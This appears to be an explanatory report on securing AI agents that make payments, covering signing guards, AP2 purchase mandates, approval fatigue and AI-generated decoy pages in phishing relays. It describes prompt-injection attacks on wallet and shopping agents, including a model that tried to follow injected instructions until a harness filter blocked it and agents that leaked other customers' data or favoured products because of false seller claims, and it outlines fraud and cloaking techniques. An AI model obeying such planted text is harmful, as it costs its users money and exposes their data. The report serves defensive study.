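In 50 of the harmful scenarios, something changed between the check and the transaction. Simulation without minimum results missed all 50, while the full guard kept the attacker from gaining anything in each. The allowlist stopped more attacks than simulation did, but it also refused 20 harmless transactions because they involved something not on its list.

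The full guard's nine failures resemble the $3 payments. In each failure, the agent made a series of exchanges that the policy allowed because each lost only about 1.8%. The session budget limited the loss to between $4,530 and $4,760. The loss limit would also allow a single $3 licence fee, because its formula permits the first $25. The payee list would have to block that fee.

The guard's extra checks usually took a fraction of a second. Ghosh estimates that they cost between $0.10 and $3.08 per transaction on Ethereum, depending on network fees, so at the top of that range they would cost more than a $3 payment itself.

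Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which a Claude model operated the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each tried the same ten tasks once. Six of the tasks contained an injection, so the models faced 12 attacks. Eight failed because the model didn't follow the injection. For instance, both models ignored a spoofed invoice and a fake exchange, and neither paid an invented fee. Haiku reported that it had tried to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked the calls.

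The other two attacks promoted a fake bridge through text planted in documentation that the agent read. Bridges are services that move cryptocurrency between blockchains. Both models proposed a deposit into the fake one, and both the signing guard and the allowlist rejected it.

A deposit into a fake bridge looks the same as one into a real bridge, so asking another model to review it may not help. In five scripted versions of this attack, a Claude model acting as reviewer approved the deposit every time, whether or not it saw the simulated result. The reviewer did worse with a simulation against a different attack, in which the attacker replaced the program handling an exchange after the simulation ran. It approved two of five exchanges without the simulation and all five when it saw the simulation's clean result.

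The guard blocked the transaction because money would leave the wallet and nothing would come back immediately, not because it detected that the bridge was fake. It would block a real bridge for the same reason, so the owner would have to list the genuine bridges, and the protection would then depend on that list being correct. The demonstration was small, with one run per model and task. Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, and told the agents they were using a test network, which may have made them more careful.

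### AgentKit's uneven confirmations

Human approval protects a payment only if the software requires it on every route by which money can leave. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a route that apparently lacked this requirement in AgentKit, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase's toolkit for building agents with wallets. x402warden, a security researcher, built an agent by following Coinbase's introductory example and found that it would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation.

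According to x402warden, AgentKit's code for paying per web request through x402 contained an explicit warning about bypassing confirmation, but its code for ordinary wallet transfers had no equivalent protection. A payment's protection could therefore depend on which tool the agent chose, even for the same amount from the same wallet.

x402warden reported the problem in February 2026. Coinbase validated it, paid a $2,000 bounty and rated it Medium severity. x402warden objected to the rating because the same agent could also give others almost unlimited permission to withdraw tokens, and could run commands on other computers.

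The demonstration moved 0.00005 ether on a test network, and the instruction came in the user's own message rather than in a page or email the agent had retrieved. A moderate rating is therefore easier to defend for a private agent, whose owner is normally the only person typing, than for an agent that answers strangers, as Grok does on X. In either case, it is safer to require confirmation whenever money or withdrawal rights would leave the owner's control, whichever tool the agent uses.

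### The true payee and amount

An approval request can also mislead the owner if the agent writes the description. A deceived agent can show "electricity bill, €180" while the payment call contains a criminal's account number. European payment rules already address a similar problem for online payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code works only for that combination.

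Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this principle to agents. In their design, separate software generates the approval screen from the actual tool call, the owner's phone signs a digital fingerprint of that call, and only that exact call can run. The last step matters because four of the eight agent systems in which the researchers could check this allowed a change after approval.

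In a test of the screen with a simulated approver that compared each request with the user's original task, attacks that relied on a false description succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% of the time when the trusted software did. When 15 language models acted as approvers, the trusted screen raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

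None of the approvers were human, so the results show that the trusted screen contains the information needed to catch these attacks, but not how often people would use it. An accurate screen also won't help an owner recognize a forged invoice if they don't know the supplier's real account number, unless the screen warns that the account has changed.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a single session.

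Much of this evidence comes from software work, where an agent may ask for permission every few minutes. Someone whose agent pays six bills a month might stay more attentive, but accounts staff who approve hundreds of invoices probably lose attention as programmers do.

An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by having the agent send repeated requests until the owner gives in. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on such floods within a run in any of the seven agent systems where they could measure it. Their own design does limit them, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with a simulated human approver.

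The main remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides actions into three tiers. The agent performs routine actions automatically, notifies its owner of medium-risk ones and waits for approval of high-risk ones. For payments, the agent could pay a familiar bill of the usual size automatically, pay a larger one a few hours after notifying the owner, and ask for approval before paying a new payee or raising a cap. If 36 of a household's 40 monthly payments were routine, the owner would have only four to consider.

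These tiers can't depend on the size of each payment alone. Otherwise the $3 licence would count as routine, and an attacker could split a large payment into pieces, each below the approval threshold. The software should add up payments to the same payee and apply the threshold to the total.

Better approval screens may help with the requests that remain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a log with a screen that used the same evidence but restated the user's request and showed the combined effect of the agent's actions. Reviewers who used the screen made fewer unsafe approvals, understood the actions better and decided faster, although the sample was too small to confirm the difference in approval rates. Such a screen for payments could replace sixteen separate $3 requests with one line showing $48 in a day to a payee the owner had never used.

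## Signed purchase mandates and what they do not prove

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent can't see the limits and approvals the agent's owner has set. The shop and the bank that pays for the purchase each need their own evidence that a real customer allowed it. A mandate, the signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy, is meant to provide that evidence. Software creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the mandate and whether its text has changed since.

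Google published a standard for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. It also donated AP2 that month to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards such as passkeys. A FIDO working group will develop the protocol further, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, so the details may change.

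### Who signs what in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider (the wallet or other service that supplies the user's payment method), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either kind can be closed, authorizing one particular purchase, or open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

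| Document | Who signs it | When | What the signature fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | When the agent has filled the cart | The items, prices and terms on offer |
| Open mandates | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | Before the user leaves the agent to shop alone | The conditions, such as permitted items, payees and amounts |
| Closed mandates | The user if present, otherwise the agent | After the merchant has signed the checkout | Approval of that checkout, and the payee, amount and payment method |
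| Receipts | The merchant and its payment processor | After they accept or reject the mandates | The outcome |

Suppose an agent has found a $34.50 water filter and the user is at the screen. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the purchase roughly as follows:

1. The agent fills the cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent chooses one of the user's payment methods and drafts both closed mandates.
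3. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the user what the mandates contain. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
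6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant then send signed receipts.

Both mandates include a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. The hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the checkout, so a thief can't use the approved payment for a different cart, and the merchant can't raise the price to $44.50 after the user has agreed to $34.50.

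If the user will be away, the trusted surface shows them open mandates instead. These might permit one model of filter from one shop for at most $40. They also include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the items against the user's conditions, and the credential provider checks the payee and the amount. A condition that the checking software doesn't recognise counts as failed. A merchant that can't confirm a condition can ask for the user to come back and approve the purchase in person.

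The merchant also needs a reason to trust the user's signature. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two arrangements. In one, the user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer that the merchant trusts. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs after getting the user's approval. The second is simpler to set up, but the merchant must rely on that company's word that the user agreed, and must decide separately whether to trust each such company. The company must also keep its signing key where the agent can't access it.

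AP2 offers weaker protection against reuse. A deceived agent could try to make two purchases under an open mandate meant for one. AP2 requires agents to wait for a rejection before using the mandate again, but it only permits credential providers and processors to refuse overlapping mandates. A business that relies on AP2 should therefore find out whether its provider refuses them.

Mandates also protect nobody if the shop completes orders without them. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a commerce protocol that works with AP2, requires the shop to refuse any checkout that lacks a mandate once the shop and the agent's platform have both agreed to use them.

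### What the card networks and x402 check

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses a different problem. Shops have long blocked automated visitors, but now they have to distinguish shopping agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the public keys of agents that Visa recognises. The requests can also carry information that helps the shop identify the customer.

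Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them card tokens to use in place of the card number. The network can tie each token to a particular agent and to the customer's permission. Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the customer authorised. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that Google co-developed it and that FIDO received it alongside AP2.

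Under x402, a protocol for paying per web request, a cryptocurrency wallet signs the payment. The seller, or a service working for it, checks that the signed payment has the right amount and destination. AP2's documentation includes a sample that uses x402 for the payment, so a seller can have both the wallet's signature and the user's signed conditions.

| Scheme | What it verifies | Must a person be present? |
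|---|---|---|
| AP2 | That the purchase matches what the user signed | No, if the user signed open mandates earlier |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That the request comes from a recognised agent | No |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | That a registered agent is using a card token issued for it | For setup, but not necessarily for each purchase |
| x402 | That the wallet signed a payment on the seller's terms | No |

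The schemes overlap, and shops may have to support several. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, and *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on an effort to connect the competing protocols.

EMVCo, which manages the card industry's shared technical specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the customer authorised the agent to do. This would help a bank spot a purchase outside the customer's permission, but not learn why the agent chose one permitted product over another.

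### Five valid checks and the wrong filter

A signature proves that nobody changed the terms after signing. It doesn't prove that the choice before signing was free of an attacker's influence.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy any filter that fits their refrigerator, for at most $40, and then leaves. The user has signed open mandates that permit two suitable filters from one shop, priced at $24 and $38. The shop lies in its description of the $38 filter, saying that the manufacturer has discontinued the $24 filter and replaced it with this one. Because of this false claim, the agent ranks the $38 filter first and puts it in the cart.

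| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's signature | The checkout and the shop's public key | Valid |
| Item | The $38 filter and the two permitted filters | Permitted |
| Payee and amount | The shop and $38, against the permitted payee and the $40 maximum | Permitted |
| Link between documents | The hashes in the mandates and the signed checkout | They match |
| Agent's signature | The closed mandates and the key named in the open ones | Valid |

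The user pays $14 more than necessary, although nothing has been forged. The signed documents record a permitted filter at its listed price, but not the $24 filter the agent rejected or the sentence that led the agent to reject it.

If the user had stayed at the screen, the trusted surface would have accurately shown a $38 filter from the right shop, and the user could have refused it. But a user who hadn't looked at the shop's listings would have had no reason to refuse, because the trusted surface doesn't have to show the cheaper product that the agent passed over.

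A stricter mandate that permitted only the $24 filter would have blocked this purchase. But the agent drafts the mandates. If it reads the shop's listings before drafting one, the false claim may lead it to leave the $24 filter off the list of permitted items, and the user would have to notice the omission.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the user's conditions to limit the damage when an agent is manipulated into a bad choice. In the filter example they do, because the loss can't exceed $40. The AP2 documentation's answers to common questions are more optimistic, and present signed proof of the user's intent as the protection against incorrect purchases. The security page describes more accurately what a mandate can do.

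The conditions help only to the extent that they can express what the user wants. In one of AP2's own examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard conditions cover the price, the seller and lists of particular items, but not the distance to the stage. The agent has to judge which tickets are close enough, and a false seat description could mislead it into spending up to $1,000 on the wrong tickets without breaking any condition.

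### Basketball shoes and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Two studies from 2026 measured how easily text from a merchant or user can mislead an AP2 agent. Both use the mandate names from AP2's first version, in which an intent mandate recorded the user's request and a cart mandate recorded the basket. Version 0.2 replaced these with open and closed mandates.

The first study, *Whispers of Wealth*, appeared in January. The researchers built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it the same request for outdoor basketball shoes in every run. In ten runs with ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first, and it did so in all ten runs. In six of them, the ranking clearly went against the user's request. In the other four, the product partly fitted the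 request, so it is harder to tell whether the instruction caused the ranking.

In another ten runs, the user was the attacker and tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' stored details. The agent exposed data from another account in two runs and partly attempted to do so in three others.

These results show that the attacks are possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks would work elsewhere. The study tested one request on one model, which Google has since replaced with stronger ones. Even for that setup, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The study also mainly measured where the product ranked, and a user could still overrule that ranking before signing.

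### Three attacks on AP2's sample agent

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test in September. They used the unmodified sample software from AP2 version 0.2 and assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant who controls only the text of its listings. In the sample they tested, the user is present to confirm the cart.

| What the merchant's text changed | Model | Trials | Attack success rate |
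|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The items, prices or payee in the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Which product the agent recommended | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The attacks in the first two rows contain commands. The researchers improved the wording over three rounds, and the success rates rose from 32% to 90% for the lookups and from 14% to 56% for the carts. The final figures therefore apply to a persistent attacker facing an agent with no added defence. The lookup attack reveals a label, such as a card's brand and last four digits, not a usable card number. Mandates can't prevent this attack because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to approve.

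The attack in the last row is a false claim about stock or which product replaces which, as in the water filter example. Like AutoDojo's false bill, it contains no command, so it can still mislead a model that has learned to ignore planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but accepted a factual claim to the same effect in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is only rough.

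False claims misled all 17 Google models in the study, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and the larger Pro models did no better than some of the small ones. The rate was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the merchant or suggest another product. Models can evidently learn to verify sellers' claims. But a shop or payment company that accepts orders from many agents can't choose which models its customers use.

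The problem also occurs outside AP2. Louck and colleagues tested the same kind of claim on two other systems for shopping agents, and it made the agent choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on one and 29 of 30 on the other. Without the claim, the agent chose that product in none of the 30 trials on either system.

The researchers also pasted a false claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, which rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the costlier product in all 12 trials. Three other wordings on web pages each succeeded in 7 to 12 of 12 trials. The assistant was apparently more likely to reject a false claim typed by its user than one written by a seller, although the seller is the likelier attacker in this kind of fraud. These tests measured recommendations and involved no payments.

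Google accepted the lookup attack as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to fix it. When the study came out, the fix was still in progress, and Google was separately reviewing the findings on false claims.

### Binding the cart to the listing

Some of AP2's existing conditions would stop part of this manipulation. Louck and colleagues checked the manipulated purchases from a further experiment on 27 models against a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. AP2's sample agent for absent users fills in both conditions. The payee list rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices. All 597 carts with an unrequested extra item passed because the total had stayed the same.

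The sample for users who are present leaves these conditions empty. That fits the specification, which relies on such users to look at the final cart, but if they approve it without reading, no software check remains.

The researchers propose an additional defence called A-VIP, short for AP2 Verified-Intent Protection. It largely ignores the wording of the merchant's text and checks whether each step matches an earlier one:

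- To look up a payment method, the agent gives only its session, and the credential provider works out which user is logged in. The agent can no longer name another customer. It receives a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant.
- When the agent displays products, software saves each product's identity, price and currency. The signed cart must match that saved listing, the quantity must match the request, and the total must equal the sum of the lines. The payment must go to the merchant that displayed the product.
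- If the user set no budget and the agent picks something dearer than the cheapest product that fits the request, the user has to confirm the extra spending.

In tests, A-VIP's checks on lookups and carts blocked the attacks that used commands and rejected no legitimate purchases. As with ROPE and CaMeL, rewording an attack doesn't help it get past these checks. A-VIP also includes a scanner that does read the merchant's text, but it performed much worse. Attackers who could see its verdict and try again got 79% of their cart-changing instructions past it.

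The cart checks caught none of the 68 carts in which a false claim had changed the choice of product. Accepting these carts was correct, since each contained a displayed product at its displayed price. The confirmation rule flagged all 68, but it also interrupted honest purchases. Among 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it required confirmation for all 16 without a budget and none of the eight with one.

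Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic, because as they describe the rule, a budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount. In the filter example, the $40 maximum would allow the $38 filter without a question. A budget close to the usual price helps, but a user who doesn't know that price may well set the budget too high.

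The study assumes that the shopping agent saves the listing accurately, whereas AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The saved listing is reliable only if separate software records it and the model can't edit it.

The confirmation rule can also detect a problem only by price. If a seller's false claim leads the agent to buy a poor filter for $24, the same price as a good one, the cart matches the listing, the user has no extra spending to confirm, and every signature is valid.

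## How a payment session is relayed, and what AI-generated decoy pages do

Mandates and spending limits on AI agents do not protect a human shopper whose session a criminal relays in adversary-in-the-middle (AiTM) fraud. In April 2026, NCC Group found Kitana, a relay platform that uses AI-generated decoy pages.

NCC Group's analysts found Kitana by accident while investigating a server with a past connection to an unrelated attack on software suppliers, according to IT Brew's *How researchers accidentally found a large-scale threat platform*. Lagonsin writes that they found a login page for a "Kitana Project Panel" on the server 15 days after that earlier activity. They also found Kitana's full source code in a directory that anyone could open. Most of what they know about Kitana therefore comes from its code and servers, not from watching a theft.

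### A hotel booking through Kitana

NCC Group's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes servers set up to imitate hospitality sites in Canada and the United States, and online shops in Chile and Saudi Arabia. Suppose a traveller booking a hotel room in Toronto clicks on what looks like the hotel's advertisement. The link leads to a lookalike domain, an address that differs from the real one by a small misspelling.

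Criminals use advertisements for other kinds of card fraud too. In *Fake brand discounts on social media prey on shoppers' fear*, Markovic (2026) reported in October that criminals were using false offers on Facebook and TikTok to lead shoppers to sites that steal card details and one-time codes.

Kitana first checks whether the visitor looks like a shopper or an investigator. If the visitor passes, Kitana's reverse proxy relays the hotel's real site, so the photos, prices and available dates are correct. The proxy rewrites the pages in transit so that the site keeps working while the visitor stays on the criminal's domain. It also records details of the visitor's browser and device so the criminal can track them through the session.

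The payment form is the first false part the traveller sees. Many shops use a ready-made form from a payment company, which was Bambora in the case NCC Group examined. Kitana replaces this form with a clone that checks what the traveller types in the same way, so a mistyped card number would probably produce the usual error message. The clone sends the card details and personal data to the criminal. Kitana's design also lets its operators use clones of other payment companies' forms.

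The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued the card. Kitana looks them up during the session and uses the result to imitate that bank's 3-D Secure check. The same lookup can help criminals target cards that are less likely to require a check.

A human operator watches the session through a web panel and the messaging service Telegram, and decides what the traveller sees next. The operator might trigger a fake 3-D Secure prompt, then ask for a password, then for more payment details. Each request appears on top of a booking page that has behaved normally until then.

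A false prompt is useful only if the traveller has a real code to enter, and only the bank can send one. NCC Group does not describe how the operator gets the bank to send it. The simplest way would be to start a separate payment with the stolen card. The bank would then send a code to the traveller, who would be expecting one and would type it into the false prompt. This would explain why the operator has to act while the traveller is still on the page.

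### Card theft on the merchant's own site

NCC Group contrasts Kitana with Magecart, a name for criminals who plant malicious code on a merchant's own website. In a Magecart attack, the shopper uses the real shop at its correct address while the planted code copies the card details. The criminal has to break into the systems of the shop or of a company that supplies part of its website, whereas Kitana's operators don't need to break into anything the merchant owns.

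Fake shops can steal card details without relaying a real site. Sicuranext's *Operation Fashion Weak* (2026) describes more than a thousand such shops, which criminals built from a single server to imitate 71 brands. The shops used the brands' logos and product photos. At checkout, a fake payment plugin took the shopper's card details and showed a message that the payment had failed.

| | Code planted on a merchant's site | Relay such as Kitana | Fake shop |
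|---|---|---|---|
| Address the shopper visits | The real shop's | A lookalike | Often a lookalike |
| Pages the shopper sees | The real shop's | The real shop's, with a false payment form and prompts | The criminal's imitation |
| Does the criminal have to break in? | Yes | No | No |
| Where an investigator finds the malicious code | On the merchant's site or a supplier's | On the criminal's server | On the criminal's server |

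If a relay is stealing customers' card details, a merchant that checks its own website for planted code will find nothing wrong. It has to look for the lookalike domain, which belongs to someone else.

One disadvantage of a relay for the criminal is that it reaches only people who follow the wrong link, whereas planted code can steal from every customer who pays while it is in place. An operator can also attend to only so many sessions at once. The advantage is that the operator can ask a victim for any missing details, while traditional planted code only collects what the customer types.

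### Who sees the decoy pages

Kitana serves its AI-generated decoy pages only to scanners and researchers, while victims get the relayed hotel site rather than a page built by a model.

Suppose a security company's scanner visits the lookalike address an hour before the traveller does. Kitana's filter checks the scanner's network address, location and browser, then sends it to a decoy site, perhaps for an invented bakery. The scanner finds no payment form or copied logo, so it reports the address as safe. The traveller then opens the same address and sees the hotel's page.

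A scanner can't solve this by getting better at recognising malicious pages, because the page it receives is not malicious. Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2025) argue that defences which react to a page's content often fail against cloaking, which means showing different content to different visitors. They propose treating the concealment itself as a reason to investigate the servers behind the page.

Criminals could hide a site from scanners long before they had generative models. The simplest method is to return an error message, but an address that shows only an error gives an investigator some reason to look again. A complete decoy website looks more normal. If the criminal uses the same decoy on a hundred domains, though, an investigator who recognises one can find the others by searching for its text and pictures.

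A generative model can write a different decoy page for every domain at almost no cost, which makes searching for matching pages a much less useful way to find related domains. The domains may still have other things in common, such as their hosting.

Abnormal AI's *Blacksite* (2026) describes decoys working against a real scanner. Blacksite is another relay kit, and its seller also runs a cloaking service. In September 2025, the service was already cloaking addresses that imitated the Polish shopping site Allegro, and someone submitted them to urlscan, a public website scanner. The scanner never received the phishing page. Two of the addresses returned an access-denied message, and a related address returned a complete shop for a fictional doughnut brand, which Abnormal AI identifies as AI-generated.

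Abnormal AI concludes that defenders should treat a clean result from an automated scan as inconclusive. Varied decoys plausibly give attackers an advantage, but neither Abnormal AI nor NCC Group measured how much longer an address stays online with an AI-written decoy than with an error message.

### From white pages to a paid service

Criminals call a harmless decoy a "white page" and the malicious page it hides a "black page". Malwarebytes' *AI-generated malvertising “white pages” are fooling detection engines* (December 2024) describes two campaigns that used AI to make white pages. In both, criminals bought Google Search ads, so the decoys also had to get past Google's checks on advertisers.

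One campaign targeted the login details of Securitas OneID users. Its white page was an entire invented company website, with AI-generated faces for the staff. Malwarebytes points out that criminals would previously have used stock photos or pictures stolen from a Facebook profile. Using newly generated faces deprives investigators of a lead, since they can sometimes trace a reused photo to its source.

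The other campaign imitated advertisements for Parsec, a remote desktop program popular with gamers. A parsec is also a unit of distance in astronomy, and the decoy was a site full of artwork inspired by Star Wars. A person looking for remote desktop software would immediately see that something was wrong. Malwarebytes thought a program checking the site's code would probably approve it, since the content was original and not malicious.

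The decoys were therefore good enough to fool software but not people. That may be enough for a criminal, because automated systems do most of the checking and the intended victims are sent to a different page. But a person reviewing a suspicious advertisement could spot a decoy unrelated to the advertised product.

By July 2025, criminals could pay someone else to do the cloaking. *AI-Powered Cloaking Services 'Hoax Tech' and 'JS Click Cloaker'* (Apostol, 2025) describes services that show white pages to security tools and black pages to everyone else. Criminals use them for phishing sites, fake stores and malware. Dishonest advertisers had used the technique earlier. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* also describes how networks of scam shops screen victims, so visitor filtering is not specific to relays.

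In June 2026, Blacksite's seller offered the relay as an add-on to the existing cloaking service. It cost $1,000 a month, or $600 for the first customers, and the seller said that seven of 20 places were taken. The cloaking service's control panel had an option to show suspected scanners an "AI-generated legitimate page", so customers could use AI-written decoys without knowing how to make them.

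One view of that control panel showed that the service had blocked 326 of 3,946 requests, about 8%, as bots. Another showed it turning away a visitor from Microsoft's network. The service itself classified visitors as bots, so these figures do not show how many scanners it missed or how many potential victims it blocked by mistake.

Blacksite's main purpose is to take over accounts, whereas Kitana's is to steal payment details. After the victim completes the real login, Blacksite captures the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, so the criminal can use the account without entering the code again. The seller lists banks and cryptocurrency wallets among the sites it can relay, so a stolen session could also lead to a payment. Most of this description comes from the seller's advertising, although a review from a verified buyer indicates that the kit has at least one customer.

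### Three uses of generative models

News reports often describe this kind of fraud as "AI-powered", which can mean that a model writes the decoys, or the pages that victims see, or the platform's own code. The evidence is different in each case.

| What the model produces | Examples | Evidence that a model produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys for scanners | Kitana, and the cloaking service sold with Blacksite | NCC Group's analysis of Kitana, and a labelled option in the cloaking service's control panel |
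| Pages or forms for victims | The Outsider and Darcula kits | The sellers' own tutorials and demonstrations |
| The platform's code | Kitana | The style and structure of the code |

NCC Group states that Kitana's decoys are AI-generated, but does not show one or explain how it knows. It had the full source code, which is a better basis for the claim than a page's appearance. The cloaking service's option is more direct evidence, since the seller advertises the use of AI.

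### Outsider's fake payment pages

Outsider is a phishing kit that criminals could rent for as little as $88 a week. On June 12, 2026, Google sued the people behind it, and the FBI announced that it had disrupted the operation with help from Google and the network company Lumen.

The best evidence that Outsider's customers used AI comes from that lawsuit. Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* quotes Google's complaint, which alleges that the group encouraged customers to use Gemini, Google's own model, to write the code for their websites. The complaint includes screenshots from tutorial videos in which scammers prompt Gemini to make "gift redemption" pages and then import the code into Outsider. Unlike Kitana's decoys, these pages are meant for victims.

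The tutorials don't show how many of Outsider's pages were AI-generated. Group-IB, a security company that studied the kit, found 267 ready-made templates, so a customer could start a campaign without using AI. The templates' pretexts included parcel fees, road tolls, fines and expiring loyalty points.

Group-IB traced one campaign from a text message that impersonated Singapore's Land Transport Authority. A link in the message opened a copy of the authority's website, which asked for a vehicle registration number and a phone number. The next page claimed the victim owed a fee and asked for card details. The kit sent each detail to the criminal as the victim typed it, so the criminal received those details even if the victim abandoned the form before pressing "submit".

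As in Kitana, an operator then chose which false check to show, such as a text-message code, an email code, a PIN or a prompt to use a banking app. The operator could also pretend the card had failed and ask for another.

Group-IB classifies Outsider as an AiTM kit, which it defines as using a proxy to forward what the victim enters to the real site. But the Singapore site was a prepared copy, and Group-IB found that it did not log anyone in. In this campaign, the operator instead controlled the fake pages in real time. A defender who looks only for relayed traffic could therefore miss an Outsider site that collects the same card details and codes.

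The counts of Outsider's sites vary enormously because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Google's complaint | Web addresses between November 2025 and April 2026 | More than 1.59 million |
| Group-IB | Phishing pages between December 2025 and May 2026 | More than 100,000 |
| Group-IB | Unique domains before the June takedown | More than 10,000 |
| Google's announcement | Fake websites | 9,000 |

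The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, treats the number of sites as a more useful measure than the number of addresses, because one site can have thousands of customised addresses leading to essentially the same place. Google's and Group-IB's site counts roughly agree.

The FBI and Google give different estimates of the losses. CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* gives the FBI's estimate of $1.9 billion and nearly 3.9 million stolen cards, or about $490 per card, for an operation that began in July 2023. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* refers to hundreds of thousands of victims and losses "estimated in the millions". The FBI may be counting a longer period or including possible losses on unused cards, but neither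 account includes its method.

The fraud continued after the FBI seized domains used by the main servers, thousands of other domains and about $100,000. Mascellino (2026), in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*, reported in September that Group-IB had found more than 700 new pages within a month. Group-IB also describes the 700 as domains, so the number of pages could be higher. The Singapore text message arrived three weeks after the FBI's announcement. Still, 700 domains would be about 7% of the earlier total, which suggests that the operation had shrunk, though the earlier total covers a longer period.

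### Darcula's forms in any language

Darcula, another phishing kit, does not need a generative model to copy a real website. A customer enters the site's address, and the software downloads the site's contents and makes an editable copy.

In April 2025, the sellers of the Darcula phishing kit added an AI tool. Netcraft's *AI-Enabled Darcula-Suite Makes Phishing Kits More Accessible, Easier to Deploy* describes a video in which a user copies Google's homepage and asks the tool for a form in Chinese that collects an address. The user then has it add more fields and translate the form into English. The AI generated only the form, and the rest of the page was copied from Google.

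Such a tool makes smaller brands and less common languages more attractive to criminals, because they no longer have to wait for someone to prepare a template. A sales video is good evidence that the feature exists, but weak evidence of how well it works or how many customers use it. Netcraft had taken down more than 25,000 Darcula sites since March 2024, but it published that figure the day after it detected the new feature, so nearly all of those sites must have appeared earlier.

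Unit 42 reports that criminals also use the same generative website builders as legitimate businesses to make phishing pages and imitate trusted brands.

### Who wrote Kitana's code

NCC Group calls Kitana "AI-built", which it infers from the source code. Kitana's documentation and configuration files have clearly separated blocks of context and spell out each step of the program's logic, as a programmer might when instructing a language model. Separate parts of the program also have an unusually uniform style. They repeat the same patterns and write out every possible case.

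NCC Group also found passwords and access keys written directly into the code, a basic security mistake. It considers this combination of tidy structure and poor security typical of code that someone generated quickly and didn't check properly.

The documentation is probably the strongest of these signs, because people seldom write in that form for one another. The uniform style could come from one careful programmer or an automatic formatter, and programmers were leaving passwords in their work long before language models could write code. Together, the signs make AI assistance likely, but they don't identify the model or show how much of the code it wrote. Dillon Ashmore, the NCC Group analyst who investigated Kitana, was more confident, telling IT Brew that the operator had "clearly" used AI tools.

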